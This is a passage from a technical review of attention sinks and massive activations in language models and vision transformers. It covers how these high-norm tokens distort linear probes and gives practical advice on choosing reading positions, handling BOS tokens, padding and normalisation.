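This exceeds 0.95 when *r* is above 3.2, so some of the thousands of secondary sinks in Qwen3-32B and Qwen2-Math-7B may be much weaker than the examples in DeepSeek-14B.

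There is real disagreement between the norm, attention and direction rules on sequences of identical tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. Every token has massive activations, so none stands out from the median norm. Attention is spread out, and no head counts as a sink head for the first token at a threshold of 0.3. The direction rule flags every token because all the states are the same.

The layer where a sink starts can also depend on which rule is used to detect it. In LLaMA2-7B, the BOS token that Kiya and colleagues moved to position 16 had massive activations one layer before it became an attention sink. In Mistral, the attention sink came first.

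### What happens to a probe that reads every token

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ordinary tokens and applies it to the example text. Ordinary tokens vary by only ±0.5 in the dimension where the digit has a value of 400, so training hardly constrains the probe's weight there. A weight of 0.01 changes an ordinary token's score by 0.005 but adds 4 to the digit's, which is enough to raise the probe's probability from 0.5 to 0.98.

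The shift has the same sign at every secondary sink because their activations all point in about the same direction. A probe for arithmetic errors might then give high scores to certain digits and newlines in every trace, whether or not the calculation is correct. With a weight of −0.01, the probability at the digit would be 0.02, and the probe could miss a real error there.

The effect on a whole output depends on how the researcher combines the scores. If one high score is enough to flag an output, a single secondary sink can cause a false alarm. The average score is much less sensitive to a few sinks. With 2.5 sinks among 10,000 tokens, as in DeepSeek-14B's traces, raising each sink's score by 4 raises the average by only 0.001. With 1,124 equally strong sinks, the number Qwen3-32B has per trace, the average rises by 0.45.

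Per-token normalisation limits the jump, but it makes the states of different sinks nearly identical, so a probe gives them nearly the same score. Short training statements may also contain no secondary sinks, so a probe's good accuracy on similar statements is weak evidence that its scores are reliable late in a long trace.

Comparing a probe's accuracy across layers can also be misleading. In DeepSeek-14B, a digit that becomes a secondary sink has an ordinary state after layer 21 and an extreme one after layer 22. If a probe's accuracy at such digits drops between these layers, the information may still be there at a scale the probe handles badly, as happened at the massive activations in the Qwen-1B experiment. When the sink ends a few layers later, accuracy may recover even though the model has computed nothing new. In a hybrid model, the size of the state can rise and fall in the same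 way before every full-attention layer.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in the experiment on short-term and long-term answers, creates all its secondary sinks at layer 16. The probes in that experiment read only the last words of short answers, which are unlikely to be secondary sinks. If a researcher applied the same probes to every token of a long reasoning trace, the probes after layer 16 would probably read some secondary sinks.

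## High-norm patches in vision transformers: what probes found inside them

The clearest direct test of what high-norm tokens contain comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

Most vision transformers also have a [CLS] token, which represents the whole image, as BERT's represents a whole text. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that in DINOv2-g, a 40-layer model from Meta, most patches have a norm below 100 at the output, while 2.37% exceed 150. The high-norm patches separate from the others around layer 15, and they appear only after about a third of training. They mostly lie in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours, so overwriting it loses little information.

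### Position, pixels and image class

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a patch's position in the image and to reconstruct its pixels. They also trained classifiers to recognise the whole image from one randomly chosen patch. The probes were less accurate on high-norm patches than on other patches, but the classifiers were more accurate.

| Task | Normal patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
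|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Average over 14 image datasets | 55.0% | 86.0% | 89.8% |

A patch of sky does not show which aircraft is in the picture, so information about the aircraft must have reached it through attention. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image.

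The evidence that high-norm patches gain global information is stronger than the evidence that they lose local information. Darcet and colleagues appear to have trained one position probe and one pixel probe on all patches, of which only about 2% had high norms. The probes' weights therefore suited ordinary patches, and a probe trained only on high-norm patches might recover more local information. The image classifiers used to test for global information don't have this problem, because each kind of token had its own classifier.

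### Do other image models behave the same way?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on six models, counting the 2% of patches with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. The table shows how often a classifier recognised an ImageNet image from a single token. Swin-S and PVT-b2 have no [CLS] token, so their results in the last column are for the average of their patches.

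| Model | Normal patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

DINOv2-S is a useful control because it has no distinct group of high-norm patches. The top 2% of its patches by norm are the highest of the ordinary ones, and they are hardly more informative about the image than the rest. A slightly higher norm therefore doesn't make a patch more informative.

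The loss of local information is less consistent across models. In DINOv2-G, the position probe was right for 45.5% of normal patches and 7.6% of high-norm ones. The lower figure is still about 100 times chance on a 37 × 37 grid, so some information about position remains. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe found the exact position slightly more often for high-norm patches than for normal ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error was larger for high-norm patches.

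The main result reverses in PVT-b2, where high-norm patches are worse for recognising the image but the probe predicts their position with 100% accuracy. This may be because they always occur in the same place. PVT-b2's final grid has only 7 × 7 patches, so the top 2% by norm is about one patch per image. If that patch were always in the same corner, a probe could score 100% by predicting that corner whenever the norm was large.

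High attention doesn't reliably identify these patches either. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a patch in DINOv2-L that received much of the attention from [CLS] but didn't have a high norm.

### What register tokens changed

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that a model would stop overwriting patches if it had somewhere else to store global information. They added register tokens, extra input tokens with a learned starting vector that is the same for every image. The model discards them at the end.

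After training with registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III no longer had patches with unusually high norms. In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers. Probes for aircraft models show that the information moved with them:

| Token read | No registers | One register |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Normal patch | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| High-norm patch | 73.3% | none left |
| Register | – | 71.1% |

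Normal patches kept their local information. A probe found the exact position of 66.3% of them in a model without registers and 65.8% in a model with four.

Registers helped most with tasks that depend on individual patches. One algorithm locates objects by comparing patches, and with DINOv2 its success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, the algorithm used the value vectors, which had no outliers even without registers, although the keys and queries of the same patches did.

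Registers seem to add little to what [CLS] already contains. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers as well as [CLS] and the average patch, ImageNet accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in CLIP and DINOv2 to a small set of neurons. Without retraining the models, they appended an empty token to the input and activated those neurons there instead of at the patches. The results were comparable to those of trained registers.

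Masking the affected patches is less effective, because other patches replace them. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports about two or three massive patches per image in CLIP and DINOv2. Whenever the strongest one was masked, another patch became massive and attracted the attention, much as the first word replaces a missing BOS token in Llama models.

### Inactive and broadcasting sinks

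A sink can attract attention because it lets a head do nothing, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, or because it supplies something that many tokens need. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call the first mechanism "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction that does nothing, and the second "broadcast".

They distinguish them by the length of the sink's value vector compared with the average for the other tokens in the same head:

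$$r = \frac{\lVert v_s \rVert}{\mathrm{mean}_{j \ne s}\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

For counting purposes, a sink is inactive if *r* is at most 0.2, broadcasting if *r* is at least 0.5, and unclassified in between. A broadcasting sink should also add nearly the same vector to every token, at different strengths.

A short value vector is a necessary sign of inactivity. Suppose that every token gives the sink at least 1 − *ε* of its attention, that the head's output is never longer than *δ*, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

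$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the sink gets 90% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.05, and the longest value vector has length 1. Then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17.

DINOv2-G and OpenAI's CLIP-L both have inactive sinks and broadcasting sinks. In DINOv2-G, the inactive sinks are mostly in early and middle layers, and the broadcasting sinks are mostly in deeper ones. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, the registers take over most of the attention that went to patches and [CLS]. Most of these register sinks are inactive, but some broadcast.

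Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction by changing the sinks' value vectors. Zeroing the vectors of inactive sinks had little effect, but zeroing those of broadcasting sinks substantially changed the final patches. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from a different image made much less difference than replacing it with the value of an ordinary token. In the heads they tested, the broadcasting sinks therefore sent mostly the same vector for every image, similar to the common tag in the "catch, tag, release" account of *Attention Sinks*.

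This does not contradict the probe results of Darcet and colleagues. Their probes read the whole hidden state, whereas an attention head passes on only the part its value matrix selects. A high-norm patch could therefore hold detailed information about the image even if a particular head passes on only a constant from it. The ratio *r* measures how much a sink contributes through one head, so it cannot replace a probe on the hidden state.

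A sink can affect a head's output even when its ratio *r* is low. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B the sink's value vectors consistently point against those of other tokens. Suppose a sink gets 90% of the attention and has a value of −0.1, while the other tokens share 10% and each have a value of 1. The head's output is −0.09 + 0.1 = 0.01. Without the sink's value, it would be 0.1, ten times as large. The sink would still count as inactive because *r* is only 0.1.

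### Do fewer sinks make patches easier to probe?

Fesser and colleagues trained four vision transformers to find out how architectural changes affect sinks and probes. The first had gated attention. The second had a global pathway, which pools all tokens into a single vector and adds it back to each token, and a penalty for doing the same through attention. The third had both changes, and the fourth, a baseline, had neither.

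They then trained linear probes to label what each part of an image shows. The scores on the ADE20K and VOC12 datasets are the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. ImageNet accuracy comes from a probe on [CLS].

| Model | Inactive sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | ADE20K | VOC12 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.212 | 0.601 | 60.2% |
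| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.216 | 0.595 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.181 | 0.527 | 54.9% |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.217 | 0.610 | 60.6% |

The model with the fewest sinks had the worst probe results, so removing sinks does not by itself make hidden states more informative. The gate eliminated inactive sinks but greatly increased the number that broadcast. If gated language models behave similarly, their remaining sinks may contribute more to other tokens than sinks in ungated models do, but the experiment covered only image models.

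The best three models differ only slightly, and each comes from a single training run. The two with a global pathway also started with a different scaling of their blocks' outputs. The number of inactive sinks depends heavily on the counting rule. In the table, a sink counts if at least 90% of tokens give it at least half their attention. If all tokens must do so, the baseline has only 0.02 inactive sinks per image.

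A separate experiment with three training runs per model gives better evidence about registers. Registers raised the segmentation score from 0.166 to 0.187 on ADE20K and from 0.438 to 0.499 on VOC12. Adding a gate for each entry of the attention output raised the scores further, to 0.200 and 0.522. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 69.3%. This pattern is expected if registers let patches keep their local information, since the segmentation probes read patches and the ImageNet probe reads [CLS].

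### Where language models fall

Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, but other measurements suggest that many sinks in these models are inactive. Wong and colleagues found that the sinks of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-14B have very large hidden states but smaller keys and values than other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this was true of both the first and the 11th token of a text. The survey by Su and colleagues cites similar results for Llama and OLMo models, and for BERT's separator token, whose value vectors are close to zero.

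| Model | Inactive sinks | Broadcasting sinks |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G, with or without registers | yes | yes |
| CLIP-L | yes | yes |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DeepSeek-14B | likely, from small values | not tested |
| Other Llama models, OLMo, BERT | likely, from small values | not tested |

Language models probably have some broadcasting sinks too. The hallucination detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* relies most on sinks with large value vectors. Small value vectors can still have structure, as *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found in models that process sound and video as well as text.

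### What a token can attend to

Whether a high-norm token can hold information about the input depends on which tokens it can attend to. An image patch can attend to the whole image, a BOS token only to itself, and a later delimiter to itself and the tokens before it.

| High-norm token | What it can attend to | What a probe could find |
|---|---|---|
| BOS token | itself | nothing about the text |
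| First full stop in LLaMA2-7B | the text up to that point | at most, information about that text |
| Newline that becomes a sink late in a reasoning trace | the whole trace so far | possibly a lot |
| High-norm patch in DINOv2-g | the whole image | what the image shows, but less about the patch itself |

The closing full stop of a one-sentence text in LLaMA2-7B is the closest match to a high-norm patch among the first full stops. It has little content of its own and can attend to the entire text. But there are three reasons to expect it to hold less:

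- **Timing.** High-norm patches in DINOv2-g have about 15 layers to gather information before their norms rise. The full stop in LLaMA2-7B becomes extreme in layer 2. The late sinks in DeepSeek-14B, which stay ordinary until layer 22, are more like the patches in this respect.
- **Scale.** High-norm patches are roughly ten times as long as ordinary ones. The strongest sinks in LLaMA2-7B are more than 200 times as long as a vector of median-sized entries, so normalisation shrinks their content far more.
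- **Training.** DINOv2 learns to represent whole images, which gives it a reason to collect global information. A language model learns to predict the next token, and nothing requires it to summarise the text at a full stop.

These are only reasons to expect a difference, without measurements to confirm it. Running the tests of Darcet and colleagues on a language model would mean comparing full stops with extreme activations to ordinary full stops that follow the same amount of text. One probe would predict the words just before the full stop, and another would predict the topic of the whole passage.

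A large norm therefore does not show whether a token is informative, and neither does access to the whole input. Patches in PVT-b2 can also draw on the whole image, though at reduced resolution. Yet its high-norm patches are worse than its normal ones for recognising what the image shows.

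## Choosing and checking a reading position

Neither a token's norm nor its access to the input determines how much a probe can read at that token, so a researcher has to compare several positions on the model and dataset being studied.

### What recent studies and libraries do

Researchers who need one hidden state per text usually take the last token's. Aparin and Gaintseva did this to compute steering directions. They also measured how much the norm of the last prompt token's hidden state varies between texts. It varies relatively little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more in Gemma, perhaps because Gemma normalises each block's output.

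The same measurement is a quick check for sinks. In the earlier example with norms of 32 and 2,236, if 1% of the hidden states are sinks, the standard deviation of the norms is about four times their mean. A small spread therefore rules out a mixture of ordinary tokens and strong sinks, but not a set made up entirely of sinks.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) compared nine reading positions for probes that predict whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, such as a search engine. At the last prompt token, before the model had written any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It was lower about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

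Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the reading position could explain part of the fall. The last prompt token and the marker that ends the reasoning are the same in every text, but the token 5% of the way through might be a word, a digit or a newline. Reading the full stop nearest to each point would show how much of the fall remains when the token is always the same.

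Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, reads every token and has three classes, and their results give some evidence about which of these makes it do better. A three-class support vector machine trained only on last tokens did about as well as sAwMIL on statements about familiar topics, so most of sAwMIL's advantage over two-class probes on such statements seems to come from the third class. However, sAwMIL transferred better to new topics.

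The last-token probes became less accurate when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied them to whole statements. They gave each statement the label of the class with the highest score at any token, so a single extreme hidden state could decide the result.

TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one, so the same text can have one more token there than in a pipeline that follows the tokenizer's default. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* explains that attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, and advises turning the option off for fragments of text.

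Tools for sparse autoencoders process every token, so the BOS token enters their data unless they remove it. Delphi, which generates descriptions of an autoencoder's features, has a `filter_bos` option, and the copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms uses it in an example with Pythia-160m. Pythia's tokenizer adds no BOS token, so a user should check what the filter removes. Without one, the first word is probably the sink and may stay in the data.

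SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes no option for leaving out BOS or high-norm tokens, but refers users to a configuration class for the full list of settings. Its GPT-2 example cuts text into contexts of 128 tokens, with a BOS token at the start of each and an end-of-text token between documents. Leaving out only the first position would keep the end-of-text tokens, which Kim and colleagues found can be strong sinks. GPT-2 uses the same token for both purposes, so filtering by token would remove both.

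The instructions for another library, dictionary_learning, mention no such filter either. According to the copy on Ecosyste.ms, the library can scale all activations so that their mean squared norm is 1. It then adjusts the autoencoder's weights before saving them, so users can give the saved autoencoder raw activations.

| Study or library | Where it reads | BOS or sink tokens | Normalisation | Reason given |
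|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | every token; last token for comparison | only tokens in the deciding part can be positive examples | none in the probe's formula | the informative position is unknown in advance |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | last prompt token, for steering directions | BOS not read | probes with and without division by the norm | to test whether the norm holds information |
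| Esakkiraja and colleagues | nine positions before, during and after reasoning | BOS not read | none in the probe's formula | to find out when the decision appears |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | last answer token | BOS not read | per dimension, from training data | the final newline gave a weak difference vector |
| Poulis and colleagues | final token | BOS not read | mean subtracted; division by standard deviation not reported | the final token can draw on the whole input |
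| SAELens | every token | no filter in the training guide | based on an average over the data | to match Anthropic's settings |
| dictionary_learning | every token | no filter in the instructions | one constant for all tokens | training settings transfer between layers and models |

The presence of a BOS token can change the hidden state at the reading position, even if the probe never reads the BOS token itself. If a paper says only that it read the "last token", readers also can't tell whether that was a word, a full stop or part of the chat format. Printing one tokenised example with the reading position marked would show whether a BOS token was present and which token the probe read.

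### A procedure for comparing positions

1. Fix the tokenizer, the BOS setting and any chat format. Print the tokens of several texts to check them.
2. Plot the norm at each position for every layer. Show the largest norm as well as the median over texts, because the median can hide a rare sink.
3. Mark the sink tokens. The norm rule described earlier finds the tokens most likely to cause scaling problems, and the attention rule finds sinks with ordinary norms.
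4. Choose the candidate positions, usually the last word of the content, the closing punctuation and, in a chat prompt, the last template token. Use the same texts and the same training and test split for all of them.
5. Compute the means and standard deviations for each probe from its own training tokens, after removing any excluded tokens.
6. Train each probe again without the massive dimensions.
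7. Run a null control, then compare each probe with a baseline that sees only the identity of the word at its position.

The researcher should choose the position and layer on a separate validation set, because the best of many probes can look good by chance. Testing three positions at each of 32 layers requires 96 probes. If none of them had learned anything, the best could still reach about 61% accuracy on 120 balanced texts, or about 52% on 3,600.

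Since all the probes classify the same texts, the texts on which two probes disagree can be used to test whether their difference in accuracy is due to chance. Suppose that, out of 400 statements, 30 are classified correctly only by the last-word probe and 14 only by the full-stop probe. The last-word probe is 4 percentage points more accurate. If the probes were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √44 ≈ 6.6 statements, so a difference of 16 is unlikely to be chance.

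A researcher who wants to steer the model has to test steering separately. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probes were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that a probe that classifies statements less accurately can have nearly as large a causal effect. They added each probe's truth direction to the hidden state just before the deciding word and measured the effect on the correct word relative to a random one. The normalised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.41 for the less accurate probe, a two-class probe trained on last tokens.

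### A one-sentence statement in LLaMA2-7B

Suppose a researcher wants to probe the truth of 1,000 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Half are false, and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. If each word is one token, the Paris example has nine tokens, including BOS and the full stop.

The plot should show extreme norms at the BOS token and the full stop after layers 2 to 30. If the values resemble those for the sentence about summer and winter, the norms will be about 3,000 at the BOS token and 900 at the full stop, far above an ordinary token's.

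A bare statement has no template tokens, so the two candidate reading positions are "France" and the full stop. The BOS token, "The", "city" and "of" can each serve as the null control, because every statement begins with these same tokens.

For the full-stop probe, the researcher should compute the means and standard deviations from full stops only. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.5 over all tokens but 0.1 over full stops. Standardising over all tokens would give it a standard deviation of 0.2 at full stops instead of 1, so an L2 penalty would shrink its contribution more.

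The researcher then trains the full-stop probe on raw states, on standardised states, and on standardised states without dimensions 1415 and 2533. The accuracies below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| Raw | Standardised | Without the two dimensions | "France", standardised | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 94% | 95% | only the scale of the full stop's state caused the loss |
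| 60% | 62% | 62% | 95% | the full stop holds little of this information in linear form |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 95% | the full-stop probe relied on the massive activations |

In the second case, the researcher could repeat the test with a short neutral sentence before each statement. In the third case, the massive activations probably differ in size between the classes for a reason unrelated to truth, such as sentence length.

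The word baseline for "France" should stay near 50%, because the countries are balanced.

If both positions do equally well, "France" is the safer choice for a probe that will also read longer texts, because it is an ordinary token whether or not another sentence comes first.

### Changes for Mistral-7B and gated models

In Mistral-7B, the closing full stop is a sink only when the input has no BOS token, so the researcher needs all the checks used for LLaMA2-7B only in that case. With a BOS token, removing the massive dimensions should barely change the result. The massive dimensions also have different indices from those in LLaMA2-7B, so the researcher has to find them from the hidden states.

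Mistral predicts text about equally well with and without a BOS token, so researchers can't use perplexity to detect a change in this setting. The null control still works in this dataset without the BOS token because every statement begins with "The". If the first words varied, researchers would need another control, such as shuffled labels.

In a model with gated attention, the norm plot may show no extreme values at any token. But some gated models still have large activations, so the researcher still needs to make the plot.

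Standardisation is still useful in gated models because outlier dimensions can remain. These dimensions vary at most tokens and can affect the model's predictions, so removing them is riskier than removing massive ones. The BOS token remains a valid null control if every layer is causal.

### Which remedy to use

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it costs | When it loses information |
|---|---|---|---|
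| Leave the token out of the probe's data | extreme or constant inputs | a detection rule, and no score for that token | when the token has collected information from elsewhere |
| Standardise each dimension | slow training and uneven penalties | dependence on a stable share of sinks | only if a dimension is constant in the training data |
| Remove the massive dimensions | large values that dominate norms and averages | a search for the dimensions in every model | when those dimensions carry information at other tokens |

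A probe on a causal model loses nothing by leaving out the BOS token. Leaving out other sinks takes more care because they can hold useful information. High-norm image patches held far more information about the image than normal patches, and Gemma-3-27B uses the activation at a newline to choose its rhyme. Activations at special tokens can also affect the output. *Breaking the Block*, which trained sparse autoencoders for chat models, found that changing these activations could improve the generated text.

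For a probe at one fixed position, standardisation is the best default because it is reversible and does not require finding the massive dimensions. It works less well if the probe reads few sinks in training but many in use.

Removing the massive dimensions is most useful before per-token normalisation. In the earlier example, removing the two large entries reduces the sink's norm from 2,236 to about 32, the same as an ordinary token's. Dividing by the norm then leaves the content of both tokens at the same scale. Normalising first leaves the sink's content 70 times too small.

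These remedies change only the data that the probe receives. Deleting the BOS token from the model's input, or preventing later tokens from attending to it, changes the model's computation. Without the BOS token in its input, Gemma-7B can no longer predict text.

In *The curious case of the bos token*, reducing a massive activation in a single dimension inside GPT-2 lowered later tokens' attention to the BOS token. Removing that dimension from a copied hidden state does not change attention, because the model has already finished its computation.

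### Padding errors

Padding tokens extend the shorter texts in a batch to the length of the longest. With padding on the left, index 0 is a padding token in every text except the longest. In those texts, code that drops index 0 removes a padding token and leaves the BOS token in the data.

With padding on the left, the BOS token is at index *T* − *n* for a text of *n* tokens padded to length *T*. For example, if a batch contains texts of 9 and 13 tokens, the BOS token is at index 4 in the shorter text and index 0 in the longer one. With padding on the right, the BOS token is always at index 0, but the last index is often a padding token.

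The attention mask, which marks padding with zeros, can locate the first and last real tokens, but it can be wrong. GPT-2 has no padding token, so many users reuse its end-of-text token. A mask that treats every end-of-text token as padding would also hide the separators between documents. According to its *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, TransformerLens avoids this by treating only an unbroken run of padding tokens at the padded end of the text as padding.

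Padding can change the hidden states even if the mask is correct. In the forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi put four masked padding tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute". GPT-2 continued the unpadded sentence sensibly but repeated the word "hello" when the padding was added. A reply explained that each word must keep the same position number regardless of the padding before it.

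The shifted position numbers probably also affect GPT-2's sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink almost disappears if the first token receives the second position's vector, and here the first real token received the fifth position's vector. In models with rotary encoding, shifting all positions equally should make no difference.

A researcher can test for both errors by running a short text alone and again in a padded batch. The hidden states of the text's real tokens should match between the two runs, apart from rounding differences.

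### Mismatched BOS settings and averages

A probe can also fail if the BOS setting changes between training and use. If a researcher trains a probe on Mistral's states at the closing full stop with a BOS token and then uses it without one, the probe receives extreme states unlike any in its training data.

Chat prompts sometimes contain two BOS tokens, because the chat template adds one and the tokenizer adds another. Excluding only the first from the probe's reading positions may not be enough, since Kiya and colleagues found that two identical tokens at the start of a text can both have massive activations. Printing the token IDs of the finished prompt shows whether it contains a duplicate.

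Averaging the hidden states of a whole text includes the sink's large values in the result. In LLaMA2-7B, if the BOS token has a value of 2,557 in dimension 1415 and the other tokens are close to zero there, the average is about 2,557 divided by the number of tokens, or 284 for nine tokens and 213 for twelve. A probe can infer the length of the text from this dimension, so if false statements tend to be longer, the probe will seem to detect truth.

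Standardisation does not stop the average from varying with text length. Leaving out the BOS token is not enough either, because the first full stop can also be a sink. If it has a value of 800 in a massive dimension, it adds 100 to the average over eight remaining tokens and about 73 to the average over eleven. The researcher has to leave out both sinks or remove the massive dimensions before averaging.

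Sinks can also distort an average norm, which researchers sometimes use to set steering strength. Esakkiraja and colleagues used multipliers of up to 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on one benchmark, where they used up to 30 because the mean norm was much larger. A few sinks could have caused the difference if the mean included them, but so could a different choice of layer. Comparing the mean and median norms at the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.
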